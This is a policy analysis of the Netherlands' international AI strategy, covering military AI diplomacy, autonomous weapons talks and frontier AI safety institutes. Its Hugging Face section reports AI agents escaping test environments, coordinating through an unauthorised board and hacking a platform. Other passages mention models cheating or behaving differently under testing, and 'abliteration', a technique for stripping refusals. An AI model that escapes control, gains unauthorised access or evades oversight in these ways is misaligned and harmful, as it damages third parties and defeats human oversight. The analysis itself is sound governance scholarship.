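For now, the Dutch system is more a design than a working example, so foreign governments can't yet see how well it performs. The authorities get their formal powers under the AI Act only when a Dutch implementing law takes effect. The cabinet accepted in April that this would probably happen later than the EU required, and it can send the bill to the House only once it has found all the money. Companies have to obey the AI Act in the meantime, and the AP can already act under privacy law if an algorithm misuses personal data.

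### The algorithm register and human rights

Dutch public bodies already use a website, the public algorithm register, to describe their algorithms and what they use them for. Under action line 3.3, the cabinet wants to share the register with other countries as an example of transparency. The Netherlands learned the value of such openness from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm.

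The register lets citizens, journalists and researchers find out that an algorithm exists and ask questions about it. However, public bodies write the descriptions themselves, so an entry does not prove that an algorithm is fair, and the register does not cover private companies. It is easier to copy than the AI Act because a government can start a register without first setting up inspections and fines.

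The rest of the human rights work is mainly diplomacy. The Netherlands intends to raise risks such as discrimination, disinformation and excessive dependence on AI in the EU, NATO, the UN, the Council of Europe and talks with individual countries. It will also support civil society organisations. With Dutch support, the Global Network Initiative already runs a project on how EU digital and AI legislation could be applied in the Global South.

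The Netherlands also works through the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 40 governments that promotes human rights online. The Netherlands started the coalition with the United States in The Hague in 2011, and chaired it in 2024. In 2025 the Netherlands and the coalition issued a statement on AI and human rights that called on countries to support the principles of the Council of Europe convention. The coalition cannot make binding rules, but it can help find countries willing to join the convention.

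### Fewer forums and the 2027 chairmanship

The number of international forums on AI has grown considerably in recent years. The cabinet thinks many of them are fragmented and that their agreements have too little effect. It therefore wants to limit itself to a few and, with its EU partners, press for simpler structures. In an earlier simplification, the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 44 countries that grew out of the G7, merged with the OECD's working party on AI governance.

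Being selective about forums makes sense for a country with a small diplomatic service, but the cabinet has not ranked them or named one that the Netherlands will leave. It wants to set up a new standards network and seek a connection with an international network on testing advanced AI, which would on balance give Dutch diplomats more meetings to attend. It also remains active in separate talks on military AI.

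Working mostly with like-minded countries makes agreement faster, but those countries need the least convincing. China is unlikely to change its policy because of a text it did not help write, so the Netherlands still needs the slower negotiations at the UN.

The Netherlands will chair the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers for six months in 2027, which is its clearest opportunity to set priorities. The cabinet wants to use the post to bring more countries into its approach. As with the EU presidency, the chair has influence but cannot make countries ratify a treaty.

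Ratifications by countries that have already signed would probably be the most useful result, because the treaty needs them before many more countries can join. Until it is in force, only Council of Europe members and countries that took part in the drafting can sign. Other countries, including South Korea and Brazil, have to wait to be invited after it enters into force.

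## What does it want for military AI?

The Netherlands wants armed forces around the world to use AI responsibly and within international law. The civilian agreements it promotes are of little help here. The Council of Europe convention, for example, does not cover defence. Under action line 3.1, the cabinet promises to keep working on separate norms for military AI and to share good practice, for its own security and that of its allies. It works mainly through the United Nations and REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of international summits, and coordinates with the EU and NATO where relevant.

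The Netherlands has unusual standing on military AI because it started much of the diplomacy. It set up REAIM in 2023, introduced the first UN resolution on military AI in 2024, and chaired the UN expert group on autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026. The Government of the Netherlands (2025) told the House that it also contributes to work on military AI in NATO and the American-led Partnership for Defence. This work gives Dutch diplomats experience and contacts, but no power over the countries with the largest armed forces.

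### The REAIM summits

The first summit resulted from a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament asked the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). South Korea co-hosted the summit, which brought about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society to The Hague in February 2023 (Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023)).

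The resulting Call to Action is much milder than the motion and does not mention weapons. In REAIM (2023), the participants promised to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for military decisions made with AI, and invited governments to write national policies. They also wrote that an army may be at a disadvantage if it adopts AI too late and may cause accidental harm if it adopts AI too early. According to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, human rights experts objected that the text was not binding and ignored problems such as AI-guided drones.

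The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a Blueprint for Action. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* asks governments and companies to apply military AI responsibly, from design to use, and to comply with international law. In the most specific passage, according to Fortune (2024), the participants called it essential to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons.

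The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its Pathways to Action (REAIM (2026)) is more practical than the earlier texts. Among other things, it asks governments to:

- train operators and commanders before they use an AI system in the field
- test and certify systems for specific tasks
- review whether new AI-enabled weapons are lawful
- keep records that allow investigators to reconstruct decisions afterwards
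- consider arrangements for communicating with other countries in a crisis

But the passage on nuclear weapons is gone. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean school of international studies RSIS, compares the text with the advice of the Global Commission on REAIM. The Netherlands initiated this independent commission, and a think tank in The Hague acts as its secretariat (HCSS (2024)). The summit adopted only two of the commission's five core recommendations. It left out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts. The paper describes the nuclear omission as unsurprising, because every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons.

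Support has also fallen:

| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The figure for The Hague comes from Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, although some other counts are slightly higher. Russia was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council not to endorse that text. In Seoul, 61 of the 96 countries present endorsed the Blueprint, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. In A Coruña, only 35 of 85 countries initially endorsed the declaration (Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).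 Ten more have joined since, judging by the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which includes the Netherlands but not Russia.

Several delegates blamed the decline on tension between the United States and its European allies, which made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The decline may therefore reflect that tension more than objections to the text.

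In February it was unclear whether there would be a fourth REAIM summit. Kenya, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, has since offered to hold one in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. According to RSIS (2026), the organisers' most important task is to explain what REAIM adds to other talks on military AI. Many of those talks now take place at the UN, partly because of the Netherlands.

### The UN resolution on military AI

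The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the first resolution in 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it by a large majority. It asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect countries' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that only 31 member states sent in their views, whereas 73 had done so on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Many governments apparently had not yet worked out a position on AI that, for instance, helps commanders choose targets or plans supplies.

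In his June 2025 report, Guterres recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea followed up with another resolution, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The US had supported the 2024 resolution, but now warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

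The new resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to all UN members as well as companies, researchers and civil society. The UN disarmament office was to summarise the exchanges for the General Assembly in the autumn. Neither resolution sets rules for armies. They are valuable because they give countries that were never part of REAIM a place to discuss the subject, and because 167 votes is far more support than any summit text has received.

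### The expert group on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. Diplomats have discussed them in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that regulates particular types of weapon through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

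An expert group has led the work since 2017. For 2024 to 2026, the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting possible rules without deciding whether they would become a treaty or a non-binding document. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group for 30 days of formal meetings. In 2024 he introduced a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the delegations negotiated.

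Bruun and colleagues found growing support for dividing the rules into two tiers. Countries would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law (the law of war), which requires fighters to distinguish between civilians and military targets. Countries would allow all other autonomous weapons within limits. The delegations did not agree on which weapons and uses belonged in which tier.

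They also disagreed about what the rules should cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal", while most countries feared it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property. On human control, most countries supported In den Bosch's proposed phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria and Pakistan argued that the law of war already implicitly requires such control, while the United States considered it useful guidance but not an existing legal duty.

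The main disagreement was whether the world needs new rules. In September 2025, 42 parties said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument based on the rolling text. Others thought existing law was enough and wanted the group only to clarify how it applies.

France, Germany and Belgium were among the 42, but the Netherlands was not, most likely because a chair has to appear neutral. The Dutch position on human control is clearer, because the Netherlands and ten other European countries had argued in a paper the month before that the human involvement the law requires depends on the circumstances. The strategy mentions only that the group is exploring the need for new agreements, not whether the cabinet wants a treaty.

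### How the talks ended in 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, in den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility and accountability.

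The report also affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). This is probably its most important gain, given the American position a year earlier.

Other countries made concessions to reach the consensus. At the insistence of certain states, including Russia and the United States, the group removed references to the design and development of weapons and to ethical considerations. It also cut the requirements that a weapon should be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Even so, Human Rights Watch considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, and counted 76 countries in favour of starting them.

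Russia still saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each country to decide how to exercise human control. Austria replied that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would solve nothing.

The decision fell to a conference of all CCW parties in Geneva in November. Halfway through, 98 countries supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the proposed mandate then shrank:

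1. Earlier in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. On Friday afternoon, the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand.
3. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, it was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

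Løvold supports a treaty and relied partly on second-hand accounts of closed meetings. But the law professor Andreas Ziegler also reported that the parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The talks will continue, and Russia or the United States can block a treaty at every step.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate in the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or outside the UN, as other countries did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could contain stricter rules but would not bind countries that refused to join. The cabinet would have to choose between a treaty without its most powerful ally and slow talks that include that ally. The strategy, published four months before the conference, does not indicate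 which the cabinet would prefer.

### Joint research

The only new military initiative under action line 3.1 is a research project on the conditions for developing and using military AI responsibly. The Netherlands wants to carry it out with like-minded countries, defence research institutes and companies. The government does not name specific partners or give a budget or starting date, and there was no public sign by early December that the research had begun.

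Researchers could develop tests for predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which the experts in Geneva dropped from their report. An army needs some way of measuring these qualities before it can trust a weapon. The participating countries could include the tests in their purchasing requirements without the agreement of Russia or the United States. The Pathways to Action also calls for research into making AI more robust and its decisions easier to understand.

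The project is separate from the cabinet's other plans for defence research, which are meant to produce better technology. AI is one of five priorities in the Dutch strategy for the defence industry, and the cabinet wants to do more research and development with partner countries and companies so that Dutch firms gain key positions in international supply chains. If the same companies take part in both the project and this research, they will help determine how strictly their own products are tested, which makes the role of independent institutes important.

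### Do voluntary norms make a difference?

The main criticism of the Dutch approach is that it does not bind the United States and China, which have the most advanced military AI programmes. Neither country endorsed the latest REAIM text. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, compares calls for strict limits to "screaming into the void". It cites the 2025 American national security strategy, which promises dominance in autonomous weapons, and a January 2026 Pentagon plan to adopt AI faster.

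The cabinet partly agrees. In its letter of December 2025, it wrote that the prospects for international norms on military AI were limited because major powers had different interests and took little notice of the Dutch efforts. It described the work as a long-term effort and pointed to the broad support at the UN.

Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, argued in A Coruña that the rapid development of military AI made work on responsible use more urgent. According to BTW Media, he also called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma" because countries support responsible AI in theory but fear a disadvantage if their adversaries do not follow the same rules.

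Brekelmans's comparison to a prisoner's dilemma also shows why voluntary norms are weak. All sides would be better off if they all showed restraint, but each gains by breaking its promise. A declaration without inspections or penalties does not change those incentives, so it is unlikely to stop a country from deploying a weapon that it believes will give it an advantage.

However, much of what REAIM recommends benefits the countries that adopt it. An army that tests its systems and trains its operators is less likely to hit its own troops or the wrong target, whatever its enemy does. Governments can adopt these measures alone, and allies who adopt the same ones can trust each other's systems more easily. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* similarly argues that REAIM can help middle powers and countries in the Global South build expertise,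 whether or not the United States and China take part.

So the Dutch approach is more likely to improve how willing countries use AI than to restrain the most powerful ones. Even that improvement depends on governments carrying out what they endorsed, which REAIM has no procedure for checking.

The Netherlands also has a commercial interest in military AI, since the strategy promotes defence AI exports and partnerships for defence innovation. The REAIM summits have also served commercial interests from the start. Companies showed their products in The Hague, and in Seoul Korean firms promoted theirs to visitors from around the world (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

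Responsible design could be a selling point for Dutch suppliers, but the strategy does not make export help conditional on following the REAIM recommendations. Such a condition would give the recommendations some practical force in the Netherlands without an international agreement.

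## What does it do about the dangers of the most advanced models?

Frontier models can help criminals and hostile states do more damage, and they can act in ways their developers did not intend. The strategy covers these dangers in a few sentences under action lines 3.3 and 3.4, which mostly list measures to explore or work towards. In July, when the cabinet published the strategy, AI agents built by the American company OpenAI broke into another company's systems. By November, Prime Minister Jetten had signed two international statements that go further than the strategy.

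### What the July text promises

Under action line 3.3, the Dutch government promises to seek a connection with the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies that test advanced models. It will also explore whether a Dutch AI safety institute is desirable and feasible, taking into account the institutes that already advise it on AI. It sets no date for either step.

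Under action line 3.4, the cabinet wants international agreements on the safe development of AI, access to it and its use. The agreements should also cover transparency and effective crisis response, to reduce the risk of misuse and "uncontrolled escalation". The cabinet does not explain what would count as a crisis or which Dutch authority would respond. A useful agreement could, for instance, require a developer to warn an affected government within hours and give investigators its records.

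The cabinet describes the Netherlands as internationally recognised in cybersecurity, with good intelligence, international response mechanisms and close cooperation between government and companies. Much of this would also help against an AI system that breaks into a network. The main difference is that the developer, usually based in another country, may be the only party able to switch the system off.

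Action line 3.4 lists four examples of AI-driven threats: advanced cyberattacks, disinformation, foreign influence and risky military uses. Most are deliberate uses of AI. The cabinet's risk analysis also mentions systems that behave unpredictably, but no action line deals specifically with a system that escapes its developer's control. Action line 3.3 adds that the Netherlands will look at AI combined with quantum technology and biotechnology.

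The ministers knew that public concern was growing. In the covering letter to the Senate, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken (2026) noted that the debate about AI was intensifying and cited a papal encyclical of 26 May as an example.

### What a safety institute does

The United Kingdom and the United States each created an AI safety institute at the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to the encyclopaedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Gore-Langton reported in November that this institute is the model for the Dutch plans.

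Testing a model at such an institute works roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the institute access, often before release. Testers may want a version without the usual safety restrictions, because they learn little about a model's abilities if it simply refuses a dangerous task.
2. Testers measure what the model can do. They might have it look for weaknesses in a copy of a company network or plan a laboratory procedure, and compare the results with those of human experts.
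3. They try to get around the safeguards. The time a skilled team needs for this is a rough measure of how well they work.
4. They give the model tools and a long task, and watch whether it cheats, hides what it is doing or ignores limits.
5. The institute tells the developer about the weaknesses and briefs the government. It keeps details that would help attackers out of its public reports.

The British institute is not a regulator, so developers cooperate voluntarily and it cannot stop them from releasing a model. Its influence depends on the quality of its staff and on what ministers do with its findings. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect, so other countries do not have to develop their own.

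It is easier for tests to prove that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one, because better instructions or a new tool may bring out a skill the testers missed. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, government leaders agreed to form the network that the Netherlands now wants to connect with. It was meant to bring together institutes from the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the EU. Members compare their methods and test models together, for example in several languages. A Dutch representative could contribute tests in Dutch, but the network is made up of testing bodies and the Netherlands does not have one yet. This links the two promises in action line 3.3, because without an institute the cabinet would have to send another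 organisation or rely on the EU's membership.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that a United Nations scientific panel described the incident in September.

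OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident and published its own report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Both documents appear in the footnotes to the Senate questions of 25 September.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a legitimate assignment and chose a harmful way to carry it out, without anyone ordering the attack. The examples in action line 3.4 don't include this kind of danger, which would be hard to deter with sanctions or diplomacy because those work on people and governments.

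Testing finished models before release might have come too late to prevent this incident, because the agents escaped during a test, while OpenAI was using them internally. An institute would therefore also have to check how securely developers run their own experiments. If it tests hacking skills itself, it needs equally good security, because its own tests could cause a similar incident.

On 23 September the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

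### Questions in parliament

In their 2024 analysis, the Dutch security services saw no threat for the time being from AI that could take control over people, and expected the danger to come mainly from deliberate misuse. On 25 September 2026, Nicolaï (2026), a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked Aerdts and four ministers whether they had revised that judgement because of the events at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

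The break-in is good evidence against the second part of the judgement, because the agents caused harm that nobody had intended. It is weaker evidence against the first part, because taking control over people would require a system to keep itself running against its developer's will, which is much harder than breaking into a platform.

Most of Nicolaï's other questions were about the law. The cabinet is preparing a new act for the intelligence services, and a draft was out for public consultation in September. The draft describes the AIVD's security task as investigating organisations and people whose aims or activities raise a serious suspicion that they endanger the state. Nicolaï asked who the AIVD would investigate if the danger came from an AI system itself: the company, its directors, its developers, or the computers it runs on.

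Nicolaï also asked whether the services could open an urgent investigation if an AI system unexpectedly began to attack vital infrastructure in the Netherlands. The explanatory notes to the draft acknowledge that the services have traditionally focused on people and organisations, and he asked why the cabinet had kept that focus.

The problem seems smaller for the AIVD than for its military counterpart, the MIVD. The AIVD's task covers activities as well as aims, so it could probably investigate a company that had lost control of its agents, even if the company meant no harm. Part of the MIVD's task concerns activities meant to harm the armed forces. An AI agent that entered a military network while looking for something else would not clearly fit that description.

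The Senate published the questions without a reply. The day before, the AIVD, the MIVD, the NCTV, the police and three other organisations had issued a joint statement on AI and cyberattacks, but it does not resolve those questions. The Dutch version, the AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026), warns that AI is making attacks on government and society larger and more complex, and that their number will grow. The English version, NCSC-NL's *AI is accelerating and amplifying threats*, urges senior leaders to take responsibility and prioritise cybersecurity. Better security would help against both human hackers and runaway agents, but it does not settle whom the services should investigate after an attack.

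Members of the House were worried too. On 10 September Chris Stoffer, the leader of the conservative Christian party SGP, asked about the safety risks of advanced AI. He cited news reports about a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and about an Anthropic employee who thought AI might wipe out humanity. Aerdts (2026) replied in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s* on 26 October, more than six weeks later, which was longer than the whole Hugging Face break-in had lasted.

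### Jetten's support for an institute

Jetten went further than the strategy on 17 September, when he responded positively to Volt leader Laurens Dassen's proposal for a Dutch AI safety institute, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026). He would prefer to set it up with countries such as France, the United Kingdom and Germany, which he said already had one.

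Prime Minister Jetten also announced talks with like-minded countries around the UN General Assembly the following week, to define the rules and guardrails for AI much more tightly. He wanted a coalition of European countries to move faster on international rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026). China and the United States would not take part.

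His support was not a cabinet decision. Seven weeks later, on 6 November, the cabinet sent parliament its domestic AI plans, the *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It wrote that rapid and disruptive AI development could profoundly change national security, among other things, and that the change was already well under way. But it was still exploring whether to set up the institute. Gore-Langton reported that an advisory report was due in December. The report had not appeared by 5 December.

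### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

The talks at the UN produced a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. Its signatories, including Jetten, pointed to AI systems that had recently bypassed safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They wanted AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control.

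Counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish list has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. It includes both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. She may have counted Finland twice, or another country may have joined overnight, since the statement was open to new signatories.

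On 9 November, Jetten signed a second, more detailed text in Paris, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Fewer countries signed it than the first text, but AI companies signed it too.

| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 20, plus the European Commission | 9: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
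| Companies | None | 9: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia |
| What companies should do | Adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access | Disclose abilities, limitations and known risks; support independent evaluation where appropriate; be able to shut models down, also during training and internal use |
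| What governments should do | Coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give all regions access to expertise and testing | Help build a common evaluation framework, clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, and protect whistleblowers |
| New international institution | Explore one that can set standards, enable verification and convene countries | No; use existing networks and consider a cooperation mechanism for incidents |
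| Legally binding | No | No |

The two groups of countries have overlapping aims, but only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed only in Paris, while Germany, Spain and Singapore signed only in September. In total, 24 countries signed at least one of the texts. As a member of both groups, the Netherlands could help bring them together.

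The Call is stricter on testing. Its signatories did not promise to pass the laws needed to make testing mandatory, though a headline summary by the news agency AFP, in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), described the Call as a plea for binding safety measures. In the EU, the AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

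The text signed in Paris no longer called for "mandatory" outside evaluation. Developers promised to support it where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that they already meet that standard. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, which is a strong commitment only where such standards exist.

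Other parts of the Paris text are more specific than the Call, and several fit the Hugging Face incident closely:

- Companies must have a way to shut down the models they control, including models they are still training or using only internally.
- Governments and companies want to agree on how to classify incidents, and to share timely information about serious cyber incidents and cases in which an AI system escapes control.
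- Evaluators should publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and put their methods in a public collection.
- Governments will give employees and others a confidential way to report serious risks without fear of retaliation.

The signatories also said that the common evaluation framework should cover the risk of losing human control, which the Dutch strategy had not said. OpenAI, which developed the agents, and Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, both signed.

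The declaration also covers open models, which anyone can download and change. Developers acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They promised no specific measure against it, and wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research and innovation. The Dutch cabinet encourages open models because no foreign government can switch them off, but for the same reason nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

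Neither text has a deadline, an inspection procedure or a penalty. The most practical way to judge the Paris Declaration will be to see whether the signatories set up the shared collection of tests and the incident reporting system, since outsiders can easily check both.

The Call is also in tension with the strategy. In July, the cabinet complained that there were too many international forums on AI and wanted to limit itself to a few. In September, Jetten called on UN members to explore a new institution. It could replace several weaker forums if it had real powers of verification, but otherwise it would add one more.

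### Should the Netherlands have its own institute?

Several Dutch organisations already do part of the work. The intelligence services and the National Cyber Security Centre know how attackers operate, the RDI and the data protection authority are preparing to supervise AI systems under the AI Act, and TNO and the universities do research. In July, the cabinet promised to take such organisations into account. In answers to MPs on 30 June, it had rejected a separate ministerial AI council and said it was reviewing how best to secure technical knowledge of AI within the government.

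A new institute would compete with these organisations for a small number of specialists. France avoided this in 2025 by basing its institute on existing public bodies instead of founding a new organisation. The Netherlands could do the same, but none of the Dutch bodies has testing frontier models as its main task. In a partnership of equals, each could easily put its other duties first, so one of them would need to be clearly in charge.

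Scale is a bigger problem. In 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for the task force that became its institute. Testing a frontier model takes well-paid researchers and a lot of computing power, and researchers must repeat much of the work for every new model. A Dutch institute that tried to copy the British one in full would probably do many things less well, so Jetten's preference for working with other countries makes sense. The free British software would lower the cost further.

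Access could be harder to arrange than money. Developers give the British institute access voluntarily, partly because they learn from its tests. They have little reason to do the same for 20 or 30 national institutes, each with its own questions, and every extra copy of an unreleased model is another security risk. The Netherlands has no frontier developer of its own to ask first. The Paris Declaration may help a little, because its signatories promised to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but they did not agree on who decides which evaluators are qualified.

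Open models are an exception, because a Dutch institute could test them without permission. Even a small team's tests would be useful, since Dutch companies and public bodies may prefer open models to avoid depending on American suppliers, and would benefit from knowing which ones are safe.

The strongest argument against a separate institute is that the European Commission already has the AI Office. Unlike the British institute, the Office does not depend on goodwill, because the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. If necessary, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Twenty-seven national institutes could never obtain such powers separately, and duplicating the Office's tests would waste scarce expertise.

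But the AI Office cannot do everything a national government needs. Member states remain responsible for their own national security, and the Dutch government is unlikely to tell a body that serves 27 countries about weaknesses in its ports, flood defences or login systems. The AI Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it is much harder for the Commission to regulate an experiment inside an American laboratory, like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

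In an emergency, ministers would want advice within hours from people they know and trust. Those advisers need enough practical experience to judge what a developer or a foreign institute tells them, though they do not have to test every model themselves. This is the best argument for some Dutch capacity, and it supports a small institute rather than a Dutch copy of the AI Security Institute. The small institute would specialise in open models, Dutch infrastructure and incident response, and rely on the AI Office and foreign partners for the rest.

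A joint institute with France, Germany and the United Kingdom could offer more scale, but the partners would have to agree on who sees sensitive results first and whether one of them may warn its own companies before the others do. Jetten has not publicly said how this would work. The United Kingdom is also outside the EU, so it does not share the obligations and powers of the AI Act. Exchanging staff and test results would be easier to arrange and could start before the countries settle these issues.

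### Can agreements work without the United States and China?

Neither the United States nor China signed the Call or the Paris Declaration, although most frontier developers are in those two countries. According to Stanciuc, India did not sign the Call either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration, which partly makes up for the American government's absence, but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not.

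The United States and China took opposite positions at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September. France, which held the presidency, convened it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that the subject belongs before the Council because AI makes knowledge about cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. According to the Center on International Cooperation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that talks between countries must not turn into a form of world government for AI.

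The Security Council can impose obligations on all UN members, but the United States and China each have a veto, and the Netherlands does not currently have a seat. The General Assembly is more open to the subject. That week, 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five speakers four years earlier. But the Assembly's resolutions do not bind countries.

Whether a smaller coalition can achieve anything depends on its goal. Sharing information about incidents is the easiest. If an AI agent gets into a country's database, that country benefits from knowing how the same agent got in elsewhere, even if the United States and China do not take part. Common testing methods also become more useful with each country that adopts them, even if not every country agrees to them.

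Safety requirements for companies are harder to impose, but possible for a coalition that includes the EU. An American developer that wants European customers has to follow European law, whatever its own government thinks of global governance. The coalition's leverage is limited, though, because if a developer refuses, the EU's last resort is to keep its model off the market, and European users would then lose access to it, as they did in June. That threat will become more credible as Europe's own models improve.

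Slowing down the development of the most powerful models would be close to impossible without the United States and China. If a developer in the coalition paused, the main effect would be to give its American and Chinese competitors a larger lead, and their models could still cause harm across borders. The Call's idea of convening countries when AI reaches certain capability thresholds would have little effect if the countries where that happens stayed away. Those countries would also have to let outsiders verify what their companies are doing. Compute governance might help with verification, but the cabinet has only promised to explore it.

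There are signs that the United States and China will cooperate when they see a direct benefit. The Center on International Cooperation reported a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. Both texts that Jetten signed also cover incident reporting. If the coalition used definitions and procedures compatible with that deal, it could later connect its reporting system to theirs without asking either power to accept a global regulator.

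The United Kingdom could provide another opportunity. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the coming British presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The Dutch government could propose the September and November texts as a starting point for those talks. Its case would be stronger if the signatories had already begun reporting incidents to one another.

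## Does the government have the money, staff and organisation to carry it out?

The Dutch government has set aside money for AI companies and a new supercomputer, but it has not published a budget, a staffing plan or the name of a coordinator for the international strategy. Most of the strategy continues ministries' existing work, so they can carry out much of it with their current staff and money. The new parts are more at risk because they compete with ministries' other tasks. In November 2026 the cabinet filled some of the gaps with a domestic AI vision and postponed other decisions until 2027.

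### Coordination between ministries

The last page of the strategy describes how the work will be organised. The Dutch government writes that AI affects almost every area of policy, and that the Netherlands can be effective abroad only if it presents a coherent message. The whole of central government will therefore carry out the strategy, while each ministry keeps its own responsibilities. This requires central coordination, but the government has not yet named a coordinator.

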